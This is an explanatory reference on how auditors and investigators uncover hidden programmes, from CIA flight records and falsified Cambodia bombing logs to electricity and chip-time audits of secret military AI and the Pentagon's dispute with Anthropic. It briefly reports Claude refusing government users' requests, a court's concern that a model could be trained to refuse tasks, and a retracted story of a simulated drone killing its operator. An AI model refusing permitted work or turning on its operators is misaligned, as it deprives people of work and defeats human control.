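After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA flew suspected terrorists between countries, often to secret prisons, and used private charter companies for many of the flights. A charter aircraft needs a flight plan, permission to land, fuel and ground crew, so each trip left records with people who did not work for the CIA.

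Journalists and investigators matched flight records with prisoners' accounts of when guards had moved them. In 2007 the European Parliament reported at least 1,245 CIA flights in European airspace between 2001 and 2005. Many of the aircraft must have carried staff or supplies, or flown empty to their next job, so the figure is not a count of prisoner transfers. A flight record became strong evidence of a transfer when its route and date matched a particular prisoner's account.

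An investigation for the Council of Europe found that flights to Szymany, a small airport in Poland, had filed plans that falsely named other destinations, and that Polish air traffic controllers had helped to hide the real one. But people at Szymany had seen the aircraft and kept some records. The European Court of Human Rights used flight data among other evidence when it ruled in 2014 that Poland had let the CIA hold prisoners on its territory.

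Invoices became public by accident. In 2007 Richmor Aviation, a charter company in New York State, sued a broker called SportsFlight over unpaid bills, and the case went to trial in 2009. The court file contained invoices and flight logs that listed where the aircraft had stopped, as well as State Department letters that described the flights as support for US embassies. Anyone could read the file at the courthouse, but the press did not report on it until 2011.

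A contractor in a payment dispute has a reason to exaggerate its hours, so the totals on its invoices need checking, but it has much less reason to invent a stop in a particular city. The Richmor invoices were persuasive because investigators could compare the stops they listed with flight data from other sources.

### Cambodia's bombing records, which balanced

During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force hid a bombing campaign in a way that a fuel audit would not have detected. From March 1969 to May 1970, its B-52 bombers attacked officially neutral Cambodia. American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* puts the number of attacks at 3,695, while other counts go as high as 3,875.

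The Air Force planned each raid as an attack on South Vietnam, then diverted some of the bombers to Cambodia in flight. According to *The Shadow War*, the Air Force destroyed the records of the actual strikes, and false reports listed the original targets. Major Hal Knight, who supervised radar crews directing the bombers, burned the real papers after each mission. He then telephoned Saigon to say "The ball game is over", American Heritage reports. The false targets went into the Pentagon's computers.

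Fuel and bombs went through the normal supply system. Crews filled in routine reports of flying hours, fuel burned and bombs dropped, because supply officers needed these figures to restock the bases. As far as anyone can tell, the quantities were accurate and only the location was false.

An auditor who compared fuel with flying hours, or bombs issued with bombs dropped, would therefore have found nothing wrong. The targets were close to the border, so the flights took about as long as the false reports implied. She would have needed evidence of where the bombs had landed, such as the radar papers Knight burned or photographs showing no new craters at the reported targets in South Vietnam.

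In May 1969, the New York Times reported the secret raids in Cambodia, but the official records supported the government's denials. Even the Secretary of the Air Force did not know about the raids, according to American Heritage.

Knight told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1973 that he had helped to falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. That was less than 1 per cent of the campaign, so his account could not establish how widespread the practice was. The committee then released a secret memo from November 1969, initialled by the former Defense Secretary Melvin Laird. Time's *More Revelations on Bombing* reported that Laird had insisted for three weeks that he never ordered false reporting, and that the memo showed he had approved it. The committee published its 512-page record of the hearings as *Bombing in Cambodia* (1973).

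The case is a serious warning against relying on resource records alone to find a hidden programme. Such records are good for detecting unlogged flights but much worse for detecting flights logged with the wrong purpose or place, because the quantities still add up.

### Missing uranium and plutonium

Investigators have disagreed since 1965 about the uranium missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The plant belonged to the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which made reactor fuel and handled highly enriched uranium for the US government. In 1965 government inspectors concluded that about 94 kg had gone missing without a known cause. The Department of Energy later put the total missing by the end of 1968 at 269 kg.

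Some CIA officials believed the uranium had gone to Israel for nuclear weapons. The company's founder, Zalman Shapiro, had business and personal ties to Israel, and Israeli officials, including intelligence officers, visited the plant in 1968. Shapiro always denied any diversion, and no one ever charged him over it.

There is also decent evidence for an innocent explanation. Uranium kept going missing after Shapiro's company sold the plant. When regulators investigated losses from the mid-1970s, they attributed more than half to causes nobody had properly recorded, such as uranium in workers' clothes, in the floor and inside equipment. This shows that the plant could lose a lot of uranium without theft, but not that all the earlier losses happened that way.

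Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. GAO examined the case in 1978 and complained that the CIA and the FBI had refused to give it documents it needed. GAO could not determine whether anyone had diverted the uranium. The material balance was a good reason to look for a theft, but investigators still had no conclusive evidence of one.

Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant had a larger gap but attracted less suspicion. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that, over 25 years, the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than it should have. This was about 3 per cent of the roughly 6.9 tonnes it had handled. By April, officials had found explanations for most of it:

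- About 106 kg had gone into liquid waste.
- About 12 kg had stayed in the metal casings of the used fuel.
- About 29 kg had decayed into another element.

That left 59 kg, which is enough for several bombs. How worrying the gap is depends on whether the measurement errors were independent from year to year. Suppose the plant handled 276 kg a year, with the 1 per cent error the IAEA expects, or about 2.8 kg. If the errors were independent, they would have partly cancelled out, and the typical error in the 25-year total would have been only about 14 kg. A gap of 59 kg would then be more than four standard deviations and very hard to explain by chance.

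But if a faulty method gave too high a reading every year, the errors would have added up instead of cancelling out. The typical error would then be about 69 kg, and a 59 kg gap would not be unusual. The estimates of plutonium in the waste were wrong in this way, so measurement error is the more likely explanation. Japan also had inspectors and cameras in the plant, and nobody has produced evidence that plutonium left it secretly.

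### When a gap is evidence and when it is a question

A discrepancy is strong evidence of hidden activity when honest mistakes would rarely produce it. The discrepancy in Iraq's growth media was strong evidence because Iraq's explanation required several unlikely mistakes at once, in the quantity, packaging and types of media. A double entry or a wrong burn rate could explain the whole 900-tonne fuel discrepancy, so it is not strong evidence.

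The chance that a fuel gap means hidden flights also depends on why the auditor checked the unit. If 1 unit in 200 is hiding flights, the same fuel gap gives an 8 per cent chance of hidden flights. If she checks only units she has received a tip about, and 1 in 19 of these is hiding flights, the chance is 50 per cent. Investigators should estimate the share of units hiding flights before they see the gap, since it is tempting to raise the estimate afterwards to fit the suspicion.

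A refusal to answer questions or allow access is not reliable evidence of a hidden programme. North Korea refused access and very probably had undeclared plutonium, but Iraq also obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s and turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons. Military organisations routinely refuse outsiders access to innocent sites, so an auditor who treated every refusal as proof of guilt would wrongly accuse many units.

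Even when a gap could easily be a mistake, the auditor can use it to decide which records to request. In the fuel example, she could ask for the depot's delivery notes for the month with the largest surplus, and for the supplier's copies. If the supplier's figures are 900 tonnes lower, the double entry explains the gap and she can close the case. If they match the depot's, she has ruled out one innocent explanation, and the engine records are worth the trouble of obtaining.

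Checking records against supplies and invoices works for AI only where a project uses something up or has to pay for it. When an engineer copies a trained model, the original stays where it was, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. Chips and electricity are easier to count, but false records could hide what they were for, much as the US military hid its bombing of Cambodia by recording the raids as strikes in South Vietnam.

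## Electricity, chips and computing time as audit records for AI

To check a secret AI project the way she checked the air unit's fuel, an auditor would need something that the project uses up. A chip remains after a training run, as an aircraft does after a flight, but its time is limited. There are only 720 hours in a 30-day month, and an hour of chip time used for one job can't be used for another. So the chip corresponds to the aircraft, an hour of its time to a flying hour, and electricity to the fuel.

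Several other records could help her:

- Job logs correspond to the flight log. They list each task, the chips it ran on, and when it started and stopped.
- Purchase records show how many chips a site should have, and an inspector can count them.
- Cooling records give a second estimate of power use, because nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat.
- Construction records, such as permits and orders for transformers, show how much power the builders planned for.
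- Staff records show how many people worked on a project.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer accounting for chip time to accounting for electricity or data, because electricity has many other uses and stored data takes up very little space. They also count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but warn that the number of contributors could fall as AI does more of the engineering.

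The paper examines how one government could check another's promises about large AI projects, and it separates checking that declarations are correct from checking that they are complete. An incomplete declaration could omit a whole data centre, or extra computing jobs run in a known one. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so a very good check elsewhere can't make up for it.

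### Electricity that the logged jobs don't explain

The H100 is an AI chip made by the US company Nvidia. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. The rest goes to other parts of the server.

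Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and its meter records 93,600 megawatt-hours (MWh) over 30 days, which is 130 MW running non-stop. The auditor works out how much electricity the logged jobs should have used and gets 74,880 MWh, or 80 per cent. That leaves 18,720 MWh, and she can convert it into compute in three steps:

- 18,720 MWh over 720 hours is a steady 26 MW.
- At 1.3 kilowatts each, 26 MW could run 20,000 chips for the whole month.
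- If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, 20,000 chips do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days.

That is close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. It is also more than three times what the general model in the first section of this reference needed. A developer could now train a better model than GPT-4 with the same compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

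The spare electricity could have powered at most 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and there are many ordinary explanations for where it went.

| Possible explanation | Records that would test it |
| --- | --- |
| The building's cooling used it | Separate meters for the servers and the building |
| Chips drew power while waiting for work | Power readings for each rack, set beside the times when jobs started and stopped |
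| Jobs crashed, and the log lists only the runs that finished | Error reports and the saved copies of models from before each crash |
| The site also runs storage or ordinary servers | The equipment register and a count on site |
| Engineers were testing new chips | Delivery notes and test reports |
| A private customer's jobs are missing from the log | The operator's bills to its customers |
| The meter readings and the log cover different dates | The power company's own readings |

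Cooling could account for the entire gap. Scher and Thiergart take their figure from Nvidia's specification for its servers, which doesn't cover the building's cooling. If the auditor's meter measures the whole site, and cooling adds 25 per cent to what the servers use, then the servers used exactly 74,880 MWh and the log is complete. She should therefore first ask for separate meter readings for the servers and the cooling, which many operators will have anyway.

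### How much a slow job can hide

The auditor could avoid the cooling problem by counting chip-hours instead of electricity. The 100,000 chips had 72 million chip-hours available that month. If the logged jobs needed 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and the chips ran at 40 per cent of top speed, the jobs should have taken 57.6 million chip-hours. That leaves 14.4 million, which is again equivalent to 20,000 chips for a month.

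But if the jobs really ran at 32 per cent of top speed, they took all 72 million hours. The difference between 32 and 40 per cent is small. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of top speed a job achieves, can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the code.

An auditor needs an independent estimate of how fast each job should run. She will accuse honest operators with slow code if she assumes that everyone runs efficient jobs, but if she accepts whatever utilisation an operator claims, a dishonest one can make its declared jobs look slower than they were and use the spare hours for something else.

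An auditor who can account for electricity to within 5 per cent could still miss the training of a large model. In this data centre, 5 per cent is 4,680 MWh, enough to run 5,000 chips for the month. Those chips could train the general model from the first section, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about five weeks. The auditor would easily notice the gap of 20 per cent, but could not distinguish a hidden project a quarter of the size from error in the estimate.

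### Checking that the logs are true

Baker and colleagues describe three ways of using sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, to test an operator's declarations:

- Inspectors count the hours in which chips were active, then work out how many the declared jobs would need if they ran efficiently. Too many leftover hours suggest an undeclared job.
- They estimate the number of operations from the power that the chips drew, and compare it with the number declared.
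- They record how each chip's power draw rises and falls, and compare the pattern with the one that the declared job should produce.

The second method needs a reliable figure for the operations a chip does per unit of energy, and nobody has a simple way to get one. The figure varies with the type of calculation, the chip's temperature and its age. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. The third method might catch a false claim about utilisation, but Baker and colleagues don't rule out that an operator could reproduce the expected pattern in fewer chip-hours.

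Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run. Engineers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could pick a few pairs of consecutive copies at random, resume training from the earlier copy in each pair with the same data and code, and check that the result closely matches the later one. This would take only a small fraction of the original computing power. Researchers have found ways to fake results that could pass a simple version of this test, so the inspector would need further checks on the data and code.

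To repeat a job, an auditor needs the model, data and code, which would be among a military project's most sensitive secrets. The two studies suggest rerunning the job in a data centre that both sides have secured and that releases only a pass or fail result. An auditor who has clearance and works for the same government as the project doesn't need such a centre, and could rerun the job on the project's own machines if she trusts them.

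### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rate each method's feasibility and estimate how long it would take to design and introduce. These are some of the methods most relevant to hidden military work.

| Method | What it could detect | Feasibility | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Chips missing from where they should be | High | Under 1 year |
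| Counting chips on site | The same, and extra chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite photographs | New data centres and power lines | High | Under 1 year |
| Infrared satellite images | Data centres in operation | High | Under 1 year |
| Tracing payments | Large undeclared purchases | High | Under 1 year |
| Sensors on chips | Undeclared jobs | High | 1–3 years |
| Location checks over a network | Chips that someone has moved | High | 2–4 years |
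| Repeating part of a job | False job logs | Medium | 1–5 years |

The table looks more encouraging than it should. "High" means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle to the method, and they assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of September 2001. They call the ratings quick, preliminary estimates and have low confidence in most of them. Even a technically easy register could take a decade if governments don't want one.

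Baker and colleagues' paper is also based mainly on expert judgement, drawing on published research and 18 interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed. They propose six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. The three that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. The three technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet. Accurate sensing might require one sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise.

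*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale say auditors can't yet carry out audits at that level.

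*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) lists two methods that could work with existing technology or rules but aren't currently used by governments to enforce export controls. One is to demand at short notice that a buyer return particular chips, which would expose a buyer who no longer had them.

Another way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server in a known place. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be much more than 200 km from the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because any network can be slow.

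Scher and Thiergart say the main risk with this kind of check is that someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, which would let another device answer in its place. The chip may also have to be online. Many classified computers aren't connected to the internet, so the method is better suited to commercial chips that might have been smuggled than to chips in a military data centre.

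### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

An auditor cannot check the power meters and job logs of a data centre they don't know about. But a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, because it needs heavy power lines and gives off a lot of heat. Infrared images may also show that it stays at nearly the same temperature day and night, because its chips run continuously.

Other buildings share some features of AI data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* compares the power needs of large AI sites with those of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, and suggests that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that it doesn't house large numbers of chips. Cooling equipment best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre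 from an ordinary one. They cite an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use.

Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, is a practical test of outside detection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the sites it has identified hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. The figure is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites. But most of these sites belong to companies that willingly filed permits and issued press releases, so finding them doesn't show that the same methods would find a site whose owner was hiding it.

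The chips' owners are easier to trace than their locations. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Most of the 4.5 million chips are probably working in ordinary data centres whose owners have no reason to publish a count. The total is also an estimate, and a 5 per cent error in it would be a million chips. But the 20,000 chips in the worked example are less than half of 1 per cent of the 4.5 million, so public figures couldn't show whether a secret programme had them.

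Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would probably escape notice. Engineers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so finding no large data centre doesn't rule out a large project. This is Scher and Thiergart's main reason for tracking chips rather than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors can count the chips as they leave. However, millions of chips already in use were never counted this way.

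Detection is likely to get harder. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt, and training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third. Together these trends would divide the electricity needed by almost five each year. If both continue, a model that takes 26 MW to train this year would take about 5.4 MW next year and 1.1 MW the year after, well below what satellites can reliably find. An armed force that wants a particular ability, such as translating intercepted calls, could therefore use smaller data centres, but one that always wants the strongest possible model would use the efficiency gains to train a bigger one, and its data centres would stay visible.

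Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of any inspection system to fail as computing needs fall. Their argument seems right for treaties that limit very large models, but much military AI work is already below the limit.

### What small models leave behind

Power meters, satellites and chip counts will not detect the training of the drone model from the first section, which needs only 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. On one H100 at 40 per cent of top speed, training takes about 13 minutes and uses about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, enough to boil a kettle once or twice. The data centre in the example used more than 300 million times as much in its month.

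Baker and colleagues exclude small projects from their methods, which apply to thousands of chips working for several months. In listing possible limits on military AI, they note that small models may often be enough for narrow tasks. The exclusion is sensible for a study of the most powerful general models, but it means that even a perfect version of their system could miss most target-recognition software.

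An armed force that buys or copies a trained model has no large training run of its own for inspectors to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model needs relatively few chips. To be confident about how people were using a model, inspectors would therefore have to monitor virtually every relevant group of chips.

Military sites can refuse entry to inspectors, and some can generate their own power, so the local grid has no record of what they use. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors, of which the United States has at least 100, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a government could supply a hidden project with hundreds of megawatts, though not easily. Such a site would still need cooling, staff and chips, and the chips would come from one of a few factories.

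### Secret work in an ordinary data centre

A secret programme may be able to run in an ordinary commercial data centre. Suppose a cloud company runs the submarine-finding software in a large one, and its log reads "government customer, 2,000 chips, 30 days". The entry is true, the electricity use is consistent with it and the customer has paid the bill. An auditor without clearance would find nothing to follow up, because the records match and none of them shows what the computing was for.

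Power draw and network traffic, measured from outside the chips, can sometimes show whether the chips are training a model or running one, though Scher and Thiergart think an operator could disguise this fairly cheaply. These measurements can't show whether the model is used to detect submarines or forecast the weather.

Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a declared use of computing time makes sense for the organisation. A big AI company that said it had spent $1 billion on weather simulations would warrant closer scrutiny. The test is much weaker for a defence ministry, which has plausible reasons to run almost anything, including weather simulations.

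An auditor with clearance is in a far better position than the treaty inspectors discussed in these studies. She doesn't need satellites to find a data centre that her own government pays for, and she can ask to see the model, the data and the test results behind a log entry. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring data centres alone may be enough in domestic cases, where the operator isn't a hostile state with billions to spend on deception. Her most likely obstacle is special access rules, which delayed Gary Christle on the A-12 by keeping existing records from him.

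She also needs the logs to still exist when she arrives. Job logs and meter readings need very little storage, and operators already keep them to bill customers and trace faults. The government could require every AI-using SAP to keep its logs for several years after the programme closes, and the company that supplied the computing to keep copies. The copies would matter most, because officials who later wanted to change the record would have to change it in two places.

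## What insiders, companies and journalists have revealed about classified military AI

An engineer who worked on a computing job could explain what it was for, which a log entry such as "government customer, 2,000 chips, 30 days" doesn't show. Most of what insiders have revealed about military AI concerns classified or undisclosed uses, not programmes whose existence a government had denied, so it is only indirect evidence about unacknowledged programmes.

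The value of an account depends on what the witness could see. An engineer who trains software on drone video knows what the software can recognise, but may never learn how commanders used it. The account's value also depends on whether other evidence supports it and exactly which parts the government denied.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to use AI to find people and vehicles in drone video. It announced the project but not Google's part in it. Google worked under another contractor, ECS Federal, so anyone searching contract records for Google's name could have missed its role.

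In March 2018 the technology website Gizmodo reported Google's role, which employees had been discussing internally. Google confirmed that it was supplying object-recognition software and described the use as non-offensive. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

The insiders were less able to establish what the work was worth or what it was for. A Google executive told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails that reporters later obtained gave a figure of at least $15 million and an expectation that it could grow to $250 million. Google's engineers could describe the software they had built, but they could not check whether the Pentagon would limit it to non-offensive uses. Maven continued with other suppliers, including the US software company Palantir, whose Maven Smart System now helps commanders choose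 targets.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers described Lavender, an AI system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong.

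If the 10 per cent rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The Israeli army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army accepted that a system existed but disputed what it did and how officers used it.

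The Guardian then reported on a February 2023 talk by an officer who led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency. He described a machine-learning tool that looked for people who resembled known members of a group, and said the army had used it during fighting in 2021. He also said people made the final decisions. The talk makes the army's broad denial hard to believe, but it doesn't support the claim about 20-second checks.

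The six officers' testimony is also better evidence for some claims than for others. Each officer could know from experience how long he spent on a name. The error rate reportedly came from an internal check of a few hundred names, so it has only one source even if all six repeat it. People troubled by what they saw are more likely to talk to a reporter, and these officers' units may not have been typical.

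### Commercial models on classified networks

Companies now announce some of their classified work. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, says they have been on the government's classified networks since June 2024. In a separate statement, it listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among their uses. The military used Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven system, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

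In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". The following month OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks too.

The Pentagon also wants companies to train models on classified data. So far, commercial language models on these networks can read secret documents but have not been trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays a report by MIT Technology Review, which cites one unnamed defence official. Technicians would put a copy of the model in an approved data centre and train it on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The Pentagon would first test the idea on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite pictures.

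One official's description of a plan doesn't show that any such training has happened. If it does happen, the military version could behave differently from the commercial one, and published safety tests of the commercial version would be less useful for assessing the military one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence about commercial AI on classified networks comes from a contract dispute that went to court. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

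Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept all lawful uses of its products. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let him exclude it from defence work.

Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws and got opposite results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The first law concerns risks from an "adversary", while the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply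 Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

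The lawsuits also exposed a weak official record. The Pentagon had justified the California designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its research chief, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record explaining how Anthropic could do this. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Without a lawsuit, outsiders would probably never have seen the memo or the evidence against it.

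The appeals court relied on a different risk, that Anthropic could deliver a version of Claude that it had trained to refuse tasks. That concern is reasonable, because tests before deployment can't cover every situation in which a model will be used. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the concern also applies to the models that replaced it.

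The judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. The appeals court cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. The California court had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

Claude's use in an overseas military operation was more contentious. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned it in a conversation with a software supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from a conservative website, says press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The appeals court described a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use. In California, both sides accepted that Anthropic's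 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. The California record didn't show what the executive who spoke to the supplier had asked.

The Pentagon meanwhile moved its classified work to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of it had moved, including all the work on Maven. Maven's users now had models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* later quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. No outsider has published a check of either claim.

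### What a supplier can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have given very different accounts of what they can see once the military is using their models.

| | Anthropic's military models | OpenAI's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the models run | Through partners' platforms, including on classified networks | In the cloud only |
| What the company can see | Neither the users' prompts nor the risk scores that a monitor assigns to them | Enough to "independently verify" that nobody breaks its limits, according to OpenAI |
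| What it can change after delivery | Nothing, unless the Pentagon accepts a new model | The safety software, which it runs and updates |
| How it enforces its limits | By contract only | By contract, safety software and cleared staff |
| Source | Undisputed facts in the California case | OpenAI's own announcement |

The evidence about Anthropic is much stronger. The government had a clear incentive to show that the company could watch or control its models, but was unable to do so. Anthropic also had an interest in saying that it had no control, but the government did not rebut its evidence.

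OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes how the company plans to monitor use of its models by the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. It contains no results because OpenAI published it the day after reaching the deal. The company says it will run classifiers, programs that flag prompts or answers that seem to break a rule. A classifier could catch a request to track a named American. But if a user asked the model to rank 40 vehicles by how suspicious they looked, the classifier could not reliably determine whether an officer would study the ranking or approve each strike in 20 seconds.

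OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model running on the weapon itself. Relying on the cloud would be an obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link, but a weapon with a good connection could in principle act on the output of a cloud model.

The contract is also looser than OpenAI's summary of it. OpenAI says it forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published text forbids this only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the directive on autonomous weapons bans no type of weapon. OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to current rules even if they later change, but the published extract gives the directive's date only in a sentence about testing. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI added a clearer ban on deliberate domestic surveillance and said intelligence agencies such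 as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

Cleared staff may see more than the classifiers detect, but a clearance alone would not get them into a special access programme (SAP), and anyone admitted to one could not discuss it with uncleared colleagues. OpenAI's managers could therefore honestly say they knew of no violation even if one of their engineers knew of one.

A supplier's assurance that nobody has misused its model is weak evidence if the supplier can't see the prompts, because it would probably give the same assurance whether or not misuse had occurred. For example, if a black programme kept running an old copy of Claude after the ban, Anthropic would have no technical way to detect it. The spokesperson who announced that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude might not be cleared to know about the programme either.

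### How a cleared employee can report wrongdoing

An engineer who discovers that her managers have faked test results for secret submarine-finding software can lawfully report it to the Pentagon's inspector general. She can't describe the programme over an ordinary phone line, but she can say that her complaint involves restricted information and ask for a secure way to make it.

The inspector general's office then has to find someone with access to the programme or get access for an investigator. Pentagon policy has long required the office to keep staff trained for special access programmes. The Secretary of Defense can block an investigation to protect national security, but the law requires notice to Congress within 30 days.

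People who work for intelligence agencies, including contractors' staff, have a separate route to Congress for an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law or a false statement to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do it securely.

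This route can fail even when an inspector general supports the complaint. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from the committees after Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't qualify. The committees received it about three weeks late, after the dispute had become public.

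An engineer who wants to approach Congress directly may struggle to find someone she is allowed to tell. Most congressional staff aren't cleared for SAPs, and a waived programme may be known only to the committees' leaders. She can tell a committee's security staff, without naming the programme, that she needs to speak to someone with access. But if she doesn't know who has access, she may have to ask the department she is complaining about. Contractors also need that department's approval before giving Congress SAP material.

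Federal law requires government secrecy agreements to state that they don't override whistleblower rights. It also protects many employees from reprisals for reports to authorised people. These protections don't cover giving classified documents to a journalist, and an employee who does so risks prison even if the documents reveal wrongdoing.

### Claims that nobody can refute

Secrecy also helps false stories persist. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

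His correction is persuasive because he was the original source. But it can't satisfy someone who assumes the simulation was secret, because the Air Force might also have denied a real one. A denial that officials would issue either way is weak evidence, but that doesn't make the original claim more likely to be true.

Claims about hidden alien spacecraft show how repetition can look like corroboration. In July 2023 David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, told Congress that the United States had a secret programme to recover alien craft. He had not seen the craft and said he was relying on more than 40 other people. The Pentagon's 2024 history of UFO investigations found no evidence of such a programme. It attributed the claims largely to a group of people repeating the same stories to one another, and said that some witnesses had mistaken real secret programmes for alien ones. Secret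 military AI is much more plausible, but rumours about it could spread in the same way.

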